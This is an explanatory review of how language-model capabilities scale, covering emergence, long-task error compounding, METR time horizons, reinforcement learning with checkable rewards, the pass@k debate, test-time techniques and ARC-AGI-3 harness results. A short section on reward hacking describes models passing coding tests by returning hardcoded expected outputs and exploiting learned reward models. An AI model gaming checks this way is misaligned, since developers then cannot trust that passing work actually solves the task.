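In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 benchmarks. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, regardless of their size or how much text they had trained on.

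On eight benchmarks, scores improved steadily from the beginning as loss fell. On the other four, every model did no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then scores climbed gradually. These four were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers suspect that these four are harder. RACE, a reading test with a similar multiple-choice format, showed no threshold.

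"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" repeats its analysis of MMLU and C-Eval with smooth measures. The probability that models gave to the correct option also stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities (so lower is better), improved earlier, but this can happen without any knowledge of the subject. On questions with four options, a model that always puts 100% on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5, while a model that always puts 25% on each option scores 0.75.

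Schaeffer and colleagues showed that jumps in performance on four multiple-choice tasks disappear when the tasks are scored with the Brier score. Du and colleagues think that only the largest model in that comparison did better than random guessing, which would make the comparison evidence for emergence. They had to guess how the earlier paper scaled its scores, so their reply is suggestive at best.

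Their own result is good evidence of a threshold on two multiple-choice exams. For GSM8K, they only measured whether the final answer was exactly right, so compounding errors could still explain why scores were flat at first. The figure of 2.2 also depends on their training text and how they split it into tokens, so other developers can't use it as the threshold for their own models. Scores also rise gradually after the threshold rather than jumping.

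### What the dispute is about

Part of the disagreement is about the word "emergent". Wei's definition requires only that larger models have an ability that smaller ones lack. Schaeffer's team disputed a narrower claim, that a model's outputs change sharply and unpredictably. An ability that improves gradually from nothing to competence is emergent in the first sense but not the second.

In *Emergence*, a review of work in physics, biology and computer science, McKenzie (2025) defines an emergent property as one that a system has but its parts lack, such as the shininess of a piece of gold, which a single gold atom doesn't have. McKenzie adds that nobody has established that such properties must be sudden or unpredictable. Havlík also thinks that arguments over metrics and loss thresholds miss what emergence is. By McKenzie's definition, a network's ability to add is emergent even if it develops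 gradually. That definition is reasonable, but it doesn't help anyone forecast the ability.

The factual disagreement is over whether small models make progress that their scores don't show. Schaeffer's re-scoring shows that they do on exact-answer arithmetic, but Du's measurements suggest that they don't on difficult multiple-choice exams, or at least that these measures can't detect any such progress. Some changes inside a network may also be abrupt, as the formation of induction heads seemed to be. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts Schaeffer's criticism of test scores but still reports discontinuities in internal measures.

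### Combining skills

Many tasks need several skills at once, so a model can improve at each skill for a long time before it can do the whole task. Arora and Goyal model this by assuming that each piece of text requires a random handful of skills from a large set, and that a model's mistakes on simple questions about the text track its loss above the floor. From these assumptions and the scaling law, they prove that competence at combinations of skills improves almost as fast as competence at single skills.

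With 10,000 skills, there are about 400 trillion possible sets of four. Llama 3.1 405B trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its training text can't have included examples of more than a small fraction of these sets. A model that handles even 10% of those sets must be combining skills in ways that its training text never showed.

Arora and colleagues tested this in 2023 with the Skill-Mix benchmark, in which a model must write a short text on a given topic using several randomly chosen skills, such as a metaphor and a particular logical fallacy. GPT-4 often combined five skills successfully. The researchers estimated that most such combinations had never appeared in its training text.

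The theory doesn't list specific skills, so it can't predict which ability a larger model will gain next. It also predicts gradual improvement, which Arora and Goyal prefer to call "slow emergence". In Michaud's account of the scaling law, however, a model can learn each skill abruptly. The two accounts could be true of different skills, but no one has decisively tested either on a large language model.

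### Long tasks

Compounding matters even more for long tasks. If a model gets each step right with probability p, cannot correct its mistakes, and makes errors independently, the number of steps it can complete with probability s is

steps = ln s / ln p

A model that is 99% accurate on each step has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of finishing a task of about 693 steps. A gain of less than one percentage point, which would barely show on a test of single steps, lets the model finish tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

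Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested how well models carry out a long but easy plan. They gave each model a list of common words, each paired with a number. On every turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Almost all the open models they tested did the first step nearly perfectly, but after 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made a mistake. Larger models kept the total correct for more turns, although the task required no knowledge beyond the list.

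An even chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake implies about 95.5% accuracy per step, well below the accuracy on the first step, so the independence assumption fails. The researchers found that accuracy fell somewhat as the conversation got longer, even when they rewrote the earlier turns so that all the answers were correct. It fell further when they put mistakes into those turns. They suggest that earlier mistakes have this effect because models are trained to predict text, and another wrong answer is a likely continuation of a series of wrong ones. Larger models had this problem too.

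Reasoning before answering let models do many more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without written reasoning, while DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version, managed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. If each model's error rate is the same at every step, GPT-5 made about a fifth as many errors per step as Claude 4 Sonnet.

The formula can also underestimate how long a task an agent can complete, because the agent may notice and fix its mistakes, for example by repairing a program that fails a test. If an agent gets 99% of steps right and fixes nine out of ten of its errors, only one error in a thousand steps is left uncorrected, so the length of task it has an even chance of completing rises from 69 steps to 693.

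### METR's time horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of real tasks, most of them in software, by how long they take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the first four values below. The fifth comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), and the last from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The right-hand column shows the result of the simple formula, with each minute of human work as one step.

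| Model | 50% time horizon | Implied success per minute of human work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes | 82.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 98.9% |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 99.9% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | at least 99.9% |

From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew twelvefold while the implied success rate per minute rose by one percentage point. This conversion is rough because it assumes that models fail at a constant rate, which would make the horizon for 80% success about a third of the horizon for 50%. In METR's original 2025 results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was about a quarter of its 50% horizon (15 minutes compared with 59), probably because some tasks are much harder than others of the same length.

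In March 2026 METR corrected its method in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, lowering the values for recent models by up to 20%. The first four values in the table predate this correction, so the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 could be as low as 256 minutes. A 20% cut is small compared with the growth in these values. The January values had doubled every 89 days since 2024, and at that rate 20% is about a month of progress. Later estimates put the doubling time at around four months.

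METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The value for Claude Mythos Preview is therefore a lower bound, and METR's data can't show whether the trend has continued beyond it.

The scaling law alone doesn't explain how quickly horizons have grown. If errors fell in proportion to the loss above the floor, doubling the horizon would take about 50 times as much compute. Horizons have doubled about every three or four months, while the compute used to train leading models has grown only four- or fivefold a year. Either average loss is a poor guide to the mistakes that ruin long tasks, or most of the improvement came from something other than larger pretraining runs.

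### Predicting an ability before it appears

Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that a model's overall performance is predictable, but that performance on a specific task "can sometimes emerge quite unpredictably and abruptly at scale". For example, the full-size GPT-3 got most three-digit addition problems right, but the version with 13 billion parameters got less than 10% right.

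Forecasts are more accurate for average scores across tasks than for single tasks. David Owen of Epoch AI tested this on BIG-Bench in 2024 by extrapolating from smaller models to ones with ten times the compute. His forecasts were off by about 6 percentage points for the average score on a group of difficult tasks, but about 18 points for individual tasks.

Developers have had some success predicting performance on single tasks when small models could already do part of them. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI used models with no more than a thousandth of its compute to predict how often it would solve a set of programming problems, excluding the 15 hardest. OpenAI also reported that extrapolation failed on a test of whether a model judges a bet by its odds or by how it turned out. Earlier models had done worse on this test as they got larger, but GPT-4 answered nearly every question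 correctly.

Meta predicted the score of Llama 3.1 405B on a set of school science questions in two stages. It first used small models to predict the loss on the correct answers, and then converted that loss into a score. The prediction was only slightly too low, although the small models had used less than a thousandth of the final model's compute. But Meta worked out the conversion partly from older, larger models that could already answer many of the questions. This conversion would have been much harder to work out for an ability that no model had yet shown.

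Charlie Snell and colleagues addressed that case in 2024. They fine-tuned small models on a task, which made the ability appear at a smaller scale, and measured how that scale changed with the amount of fine-tuning data. They could then predict whether the ability would appear in an ordinary model with up to four times as much compute. This is useful, but it only looks about a year ahead, because the compute for leading models grows by about that much each year.

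Schaeffer and other colleagues showed in 2024 that a model's score on a multiple-choice test depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong options as well as the right one, and that the probabilities of the wrong options are harder to extrapolate. Nicholas Lourie and colleagues re-examined earlier scaling results in 2025 and found that performance followed a simple, predictable trend on only 39% of the tasks.

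A developer that keeps its training recipe fixed can forecast loss across a thousandfold increase in compute or more. It can sometimes forecast performance on a task just as far ahead, if its small models already make measurable progress on that task. If all the small models score no better than chance, the best demonstrated forecast extends only to about four times the compute already used. Forecasting performance on a task also requires someone to have thought of the task and written a test for it.

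## Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers

Developers can train a model on any test that a program can grade. This method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, needs only questions and a way to check the answers, because the model writes its own attempts instead of learning from existing text as it does in pretraining.

### One round of training

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe the version that DeepSeek used, called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Suppose the question is 17 × 24, and the group has four answers:

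1. The model writes four answers, which differ because the software picks tokens partly at random.
2. A program compares each final result with 408 and gives a reward of 1 if it matches and 0 if it doesn't. Say only one answer is right.
3. The program works out each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58.
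4. Gradient descent makes every token in the right answer more probable and every token in the wrong answers less probable, in proportion to these advantages.

Training on a correct answer is close to ordinary next-token training on text that the model wrote itself. Two safeguards limit how much each update can change the token probabilities and how far the model can drift from an earlier copy of itself.

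The training signal is crude because every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If a correct answer includes a pointless detour, training makes the detour more likely too. Training reliably favors useful steps over useless ones only across a very large number of attempts. DeepSeek's R1-Zero model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions per training step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers.

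If all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. With n answers and a probability p of getting each one right, the chance of a useful group is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

A group of 16 attempts has an 81% chance of being useful, meaning that it contains both right and wrong answers, when the model is right 10% of the time. The chance is 15% when the model is right 1% of the time. If it is right once in 10,000 attempts, only about one group in 600 is useful. An untrained network would almost never produce a correct solution, so the method depends on pretraining for its first successes. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) got better results in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* by leaving out groups with identical rewards and permanently dropping questions once the model got them right at least 90%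 of the time.

### Mathematics, code and tools

Only the checking step depends on the subject. For mathematics, a program can compare final answers. For programming, it can run the model's code against a set of tests. For tool use, the attempt includes actions such as clicks and searches, and a program checks the outcome, such as whether a mock shop has received the right order.

The check has to be reliable, and developers put some work into making it so. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes a pipeline that starts with 450,000 proposed code changes from GitHub. It keeps a change only if at least one test fails without it, all the tests that failed without it pass with it, and no other test breaks. After this and other filters, 21,336 tasks remain, fewer than one in twenty. Many other fields have no archive like GitHub, so people have to build the tasks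 by hand.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, released in January 2025, by applying reinforcement learning directly to its V3 base model, whereas most developers first fine-tuned a model on worked solutions. DeepSeek prompted the model to reason before answering but didn't specify how. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct and whether the model put its reasoning and answer in separate marked sections.

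On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, the model's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. The 77.9% figure comes from the revised paper, and early accounts such as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) give 71.0%.

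The answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. The model increasingly checked its work, went back over earlier steps and tried alternatives, and at one point in training it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often. Nobody had rewarded any of this directly. But one late jump in score and length is explained by a change DeepSeek made at step 8,200, when it doubled the maximum answer length.

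It's harder to say how unexpected these behaviours were. DeepSeek had skipped the worked solutions because it thought human examples might limit what the model could discover, so it was hoping for behaviours like these. They may not have been new to the model either, because people often correct themselves in writing and a base model learns to predict that writing. R1-Zero's reasoning also mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read, which DeepSeek hadn't wanted.

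### New abilities or more reliable ones

The obvious question is whether training like this creates abilities or makes existing ones reliable. Most of the evidence compares two scores. Pass@1 is the share of problems a model solves with one attempt, and pass@k is the share it solves at least once in k attempts. If the model has a probability p of solving a problem, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. An invented test with two problems shows how the scores can move in opposite directions:

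| Model | Chance of solving A | Chance of solving B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 2% | 21% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning solved more mathematics, programming and visual reasoning problems than their base models when given one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts per problem. When the researchers trained a model themselves, its success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% with one attempt per problem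 but fell with 256.

With hundreds of attempts, a model might guess the right number, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to very hard problems. On the 25 hardest solvable questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model produced valid reasoning for 24 and the trained model for 23. The base model was also quite likely to write the trained model's solutions, although that comparison covered only two problems. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what the training can achieve. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, did raise scores at every number of attempts.

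Yue and colleagues left open whether more training would change their result. The main reply is ProRL, another project from 2025. Its researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks, with extra measures to keep its answers varied. According to Khatri and colleagues' summary of the project, this longer training produced solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities.

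*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) supports parts of both positions. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 48,000 mathematics problems. On mathematics, they mostly saw Yue's pattern of higher pass@1 and lower pass@1024. On BoxNet, a task the base model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding programming problems to the training reversed the direction of the change on one coding benchmark.

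They also compared how the models solved problems, using 16 answers per question from each. The trained model used fewer different approaches per question, 2.66 on average compared with 3.24. But 12.7% of its answers used an approach that appeared in none of the base model's 16. On one programming question, all 16 of the base model's answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's used a faster binary search. The base model may still have used binary search if sampled more. If it uses an approach 5% of the time, 16 answers will miss it 44% of the time.

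The same weakness affects *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), which reports that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem would still fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time, and raising that chance to 1% would make the problem look newly solvable. The study more convincingly explains falling pass@256 by showing that the model becomes able to solve some problems but stops solving others, and that overtraining increases the losses. A falling total therefore doesn't mean the model gained nothing.

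*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems that the base model solves only occasionally. Training can settle on a common wrong approach before the model happens to produce the rare right one. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) is closer to Yue's position. In a fairly narrow test of reasoning, it finds that training changes which outputs a model produces but not how the model internally represents arithmetic errors.

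A 2025 experiment by Rulin Shao and colleagues also favours Yue's side. They gave a Qwen mathematics model random rewards, and its score on a standard test rose by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Random rewards can't have taught the model any mathematics, so the training must have brought out something it already had. But random rewards did little for models from other families. This is a reason for caution, because much of the evidence in this dispute comes from Qwen models.

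*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests a way to reconcile the two positions, based on how errors compound over long tasks. Suppose a problem takes 50 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in 70,000 attempts. If training raises the accuracy of each step to 95%, it will succeed about once in 13. The model could already do every step, so in one sense training created nothing new, but it now regularly solves a problem it almost never solved before. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether this kind of improvement counts as a new capability.

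Yue's results still matter for developers, because a model that no longer produces correct answers it used to give occasionally can't recover them through more training of the same kind. None of these studies tested training runs as large as those at the leading companies.

### How performance grows with training

A score on a fixed set of problems can't exceed 100%, so Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve that levels off:

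R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of answers that are right after training with compute C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling on R, C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. When B is 2, close to the value for the team's best recipe in one comparison, doubling compute from C_mid brings the model to 80% of the possible gain. A second doubling brings it to 94%, and a third to 98%.

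The team used more than 400,000 hours of chip time in total. In the longest run, on a model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely predicted the results at 100,000 hours. This is good evidence that developers can forecast such a run, at least on held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems. The team mostly tested mathematics.

The performance ceiling depends on the training recipe and the model. Letting the model write longer answers slowed training at first but raised the ceiling. A larger model beat the 8-billion-parameter model's final score using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Some methods that did better in short runs had lower ceilings, much as Sutton would have expected.

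The gains from separate fixes evidently overlap, so adding them up would overstate the total. For example, one apparently easy improvement addresses a slight difference in how the software that generates answers and the software that updates the weights round numbers. Calculating the network's last layer more precisely in both raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. But when the researchers removed this fix from their finished recipe, the 8-billion-parameter model did about as well.

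### Ord's argument about cost

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in October 2025 that this kind of training scales poorly. He read the slopes off charts OpenAI published for its o1 and o3 reasoning models. On AIME, 100 times as much training compute raised the score from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much. He also argued that most of the gain came from much longer reasoning, about 30 times longer in one early example, which developers have to pay for on every request.

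Ord argued that the gains looked cheap only because developers started with so little reinforcement learning. If a developer spends 5% as much on it as on pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total training bill by 43%. If the developer spends equal amounts on both, the same increase multiplies the bill by 5.5. Ord thought the leading companies were close to equal spending and that one more tenfold increase might be the last cheap one.

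One reply is that longer reasoning is partly a product of the training, since a base model given more tokens to reason with doesn't necessarily use them well. Training can also shorten the reasoning a model needs. By Ord's own estimate, o3 needed about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to match it on two benchmarks. A company that spends more on answering requests than on training could recover a large training bill by using fewer tokens per request.

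Ord's slopes also come from a few charts by one company, and the o1 chart has no numbers on its compute axis. Khatri's results suggest that a better training recipe would change the slopes. Another reply is that reinforcement learning could matter without raising general ability, if it gives models enough particular skills to start preparing their own training tasks.

Benchmark scores have risen very quickly since Ord wrote, but developers changed pretraining, recipes and the length of reasoning at the same time, so the rise doesn't settle the argument. Kourabi and Patel, who write for the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, offer somewhat better evidence that the training itself is powerful. They say OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of gains therefore came from later training stages. If they are right, this suggests that past reinforcement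 learning was valuable, but it doesn't show that developers can afford the next tenfold increase.

Developers disclose little about how much compute they use for this stage. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 100,000 chip-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. OpenAI reported a more than tenfold increase from o1 to o3, and a chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. DeepSeek said in December 2025 that, for V3.2, its budget for all training after pretraining had passed 10% of the pretraining cost. Outside estimates by Kourabi and Patel put the share at about 5% for Alibaba's Qwen and below 5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the range is this wide, Ord's limit applies to some companies much sooner than to others.

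### Reward hacking

Training makes any behavior that earns reward more likely, whether or not the developer wanted it. If a coding task has three tests, a model can pass them all by writing a program that returns the three expected outputs without solving the task. This is called reward hacking. More training can make it worse, because the model has more chances to find the shortcut and each success makes it more likely to use the shortcut again.

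Models can especially easily exploit learned reward models, which are networks trained to score answers that can't be checked exactly, such as essays. DeepSeek avoided them for reasoning tasks because it had seen this happen during large-scale training, according to its preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo et al., 2025). It did use them to reward helpfulness in the final R1 model, but only in the last 400 of the final training stage's 1,700 steps. Guo and colleagues still describe scaling up reinforcement learning without a reliable reward as an open problem.

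### Tasks without an automatic check

If training on checkable tasks also improved everything else, it would matter less that other tasks lack a check. DeepSeek's results at successive stages of building R1 give some idea of how far the benefit spreads. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard both use a model to judge responses to open-ended requests.

| Version | Latest training | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
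|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dev1 | Fine-tuning on a few thousand conversational examples | 59.0 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks | 74.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| Dev3 | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 mixed examples | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning with checks and learned rewards | 79.8 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks added 15 points on AIME but only about 6 on AlpacaEval, and the Arena-Hard score fell. The large gains on open-ended requests came when DeepSeek rewarded helpfulness directly. Even those gains may be overstated, because DeepSeek used Arena-Hard's prompt format to produce the preference data for its helpfulness reward.

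Cheng and colleagues found that the effect on other subjects also depends on the starting model. They trained Qwen and Google's Gemma on the same mathematics problems, and both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. Fine-tuning on worked solutions was riskier for Gemma, which then did worse on every kind of task outside mathematics. A rising mathematics score therefore doesn't show that a model is also improving at subjects whose answers can't be checked, so a developer has to test each of those subjects separately.

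## Gains without retraining: longer reasoning, repeated attempts and tools

A model can give much better answers without any change to its weights. The best-known example is chain-of-thought prompting, which researchers at Google published in 2022. Putting eight worked solutions in the prompt raised PaLM's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 18% to 57%. A few months later, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues left out the worked solutions and added only "Let's think step by step", which raised the score of a version of GPT-3 on the same problems from 10% to 41%.

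Longer reasoning works partly because the model does more computation with every extra token. A model that writes 200 tokens of working before a one-token answer does about 200 times as much computation on the problem as one that answers immediately, and each step can build on earlier ones.

GPT-3 had been available since 2020, so people with access could probably have found this easy improvement a year or more earlier. It has only a weak effect on small models, which may be one reason nobody published it sooner.

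Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared many such techniques by their compute-equivalent gain. If a model without web search would need five times the training compute to match its score with web search, then web search has a gain of 5. They reviewed tools, prompting methods, scaffolding (software that organises a model's steps), choosing among several solutions, and generating data. Most of the techniques had gains above 5, and some above 20. Leading developers were increasing training compute four- to fivefold a year, so these gains were equivalent to about one or two years of that growth.

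Some of these techniques change the weights slightly through fine-tuning, which typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The estimates come from other people's published results, and each applies only to the tasks on which it was measured. Multiplying the gains together would overstate the total, because several of the techniques fix the same weakness.

### What training has absorbed

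Developers have since trained much of this into the models. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how chain of thought began as software wrapped around GPT-3, became an internal project at OpenAI, and reached the public as o1. In 2025 Lennart Meincke and colleagues at the Wharton School found that asking OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini to think step by step raised their scores by about three percentage points, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by about as much. Training therefore seems to give reasoning models nearly all of the gain that this prompt used to provide. Nobody has a comparable figure for Davidson's whole list.

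In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research, said the most interesting difference between o1-preview and o3 was that o3 could use tools while reasoning. OpenAI already knew it wanted this when it trained o1, but took six months to build and release it. McGrew offered this as proof of how easy the available improvements were, which is slightly odd, since the idea was obvious but the work was hard. He expected the next steps to be much less obvious, and progress in reasoning to slow as developers used up the early gains.

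### Repeated attempts

A developer can also run the model several times on the same problem. A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 99% chance in a hundred, by the pass@k formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Those figures assume that attempts are independent and that every problem has the same chance of being solved. If a model instead always solves 5% of the problems and never solves the others, its average is still 5%, but a hundred attempts solve no more problems than one. Real models fall in between. In 2024 Bradley Brown and colleagues gave a DeepSeek model up to 250 attempts at each task in SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real software bugs to fix. The share of tasks it solved at least once rose from 16% with one attempt to 56% with 250. With p at 16% for every task, the formula would predict success on practically all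 of them.

A person or program also has to pick out the right answer. Software tests do this for bug fixes. Brown's team also tried mathematics problems, where the selection method had no access to the correct answers. As the number of attempts increased from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems that a small Llama 3 model solved at least once rose from roughly 80% to over 95%. But when the researchers chose the most common answer to each problem, the share answered correctly stayed at about 40%.

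The gains from voting level off because it selects the model's most common answer, which may be wrong. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, adding votes only makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

An imperfect checker has a similar limit. Suppose it accepts every right answer and a fraction f of the wrong ones, and the developer keeps the first answer it accepts. The chance that this answer is right is

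p / (p + (1 − p)f)

If 5% of a model's attempts are correct, and a checker accepts every correct answer but also 1% of wrong ones, then 84% of the accepted answers are correct. If the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers, only 34% are. These shares don't depend on the number of attempts, so past a certain point a developer gains more from a better checker than from more attempts.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small video games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests of how well AI systems handle unfamiliar problems. The games are turn-based and played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. A player has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. The games come with no instructions and contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting.

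The foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished it without having seen it before, so the figure doesn't mean that most people can solve every game. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the 25 public games.

The scoring penalizes wasted moves heavily. For each level a model completes, the foundation divides the number of actions a good human player takes by the number the model took and squares the result, so a model that takes twice as many actions gets 25%. Later levels count for more, and a run stops once the model has used five times as many actions as the human player.

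When the test came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the 55 semi-private games used to test commercial models, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. The models had no tools and very little supporting software, because the foundation wanted to measure the model itself rather than the skill of whoever built its harness.

The foundation already had evidence that the harness mattered. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how it hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried them on the other public games. With one harness, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. So the model could see the grid and issue moves well enough, but a strategy built for some games did not help with others.

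*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a more general problem that OpenAI found in July. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes but had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, in which the model's software summarises a long history and continues from the summary. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using a sixth as many output tokens.

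On 3 September, the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the foundation published scores for it on two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the private reasoning and uses compaction, much as OpenAI had done in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for the semi-private games:

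| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Standard cost | Adapter score | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

On the Standard harness, raising the reasoning level from low to medium adds 21 points, while the last two increases add about 4 each. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that scores typically level off like this as thinking time increases.

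Surprisingly, the model did much better with no reasoning than with low reasoning effort. A plausible explanation is that without private reasoning, the model works through the problem in its visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps. At low effort, it may do that work in private reasoning, which the harness doesn't keep.

The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% shows that Astra's weights could support nearly perfect play and that the Standard harness prevented much of it. It's weaker evidence that models in general have a lot of unused ability. OpenAI already used both features in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, and had trained its models to work with them, so the adapter mostly removed a handicap specific to the test. The same change probably wouldn't add another 37 points on ordinary work.

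The weights also mattered a great deal. With the same two features, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, even though these are easier than the games on which Astra scored over 96%. On the official harness, Sol had scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared this score with Astra's 99.9%, when the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%. That is still an eightfold improvement in under two months.

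Astra's play surprised the people who built the test, who had expected that an AI able to finish a game might still need many more moves than a person. With the adapter and at maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize calls this meaningful progress but doesn't call Astra a human-level general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the world lacks.

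### Many agents in parallel

A developer with enough money can run thousands of copies of a model at once and let them exchange messages. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, which about 10,000 agents worked on together for 88 hours, made this approach look very powerful.

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), the futurist Ramez Naam accepts that more agents finish work sooner but argues that they do little to help the group solve harder problems. He distinguishes several kinds of diminishing returns. If output grows as the square root of the number of agents, doubling output takes four times as many agents. If it grows as the number of agents to the power 0.1, doubling output takes 1,024 times as many. With logarithmic returns, every tenfold increase in agents adds the same fixed amount of output, and some returns are weaker than that. He thinks the clearest evidence from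 larger teams shows logarithmic returns or worse.

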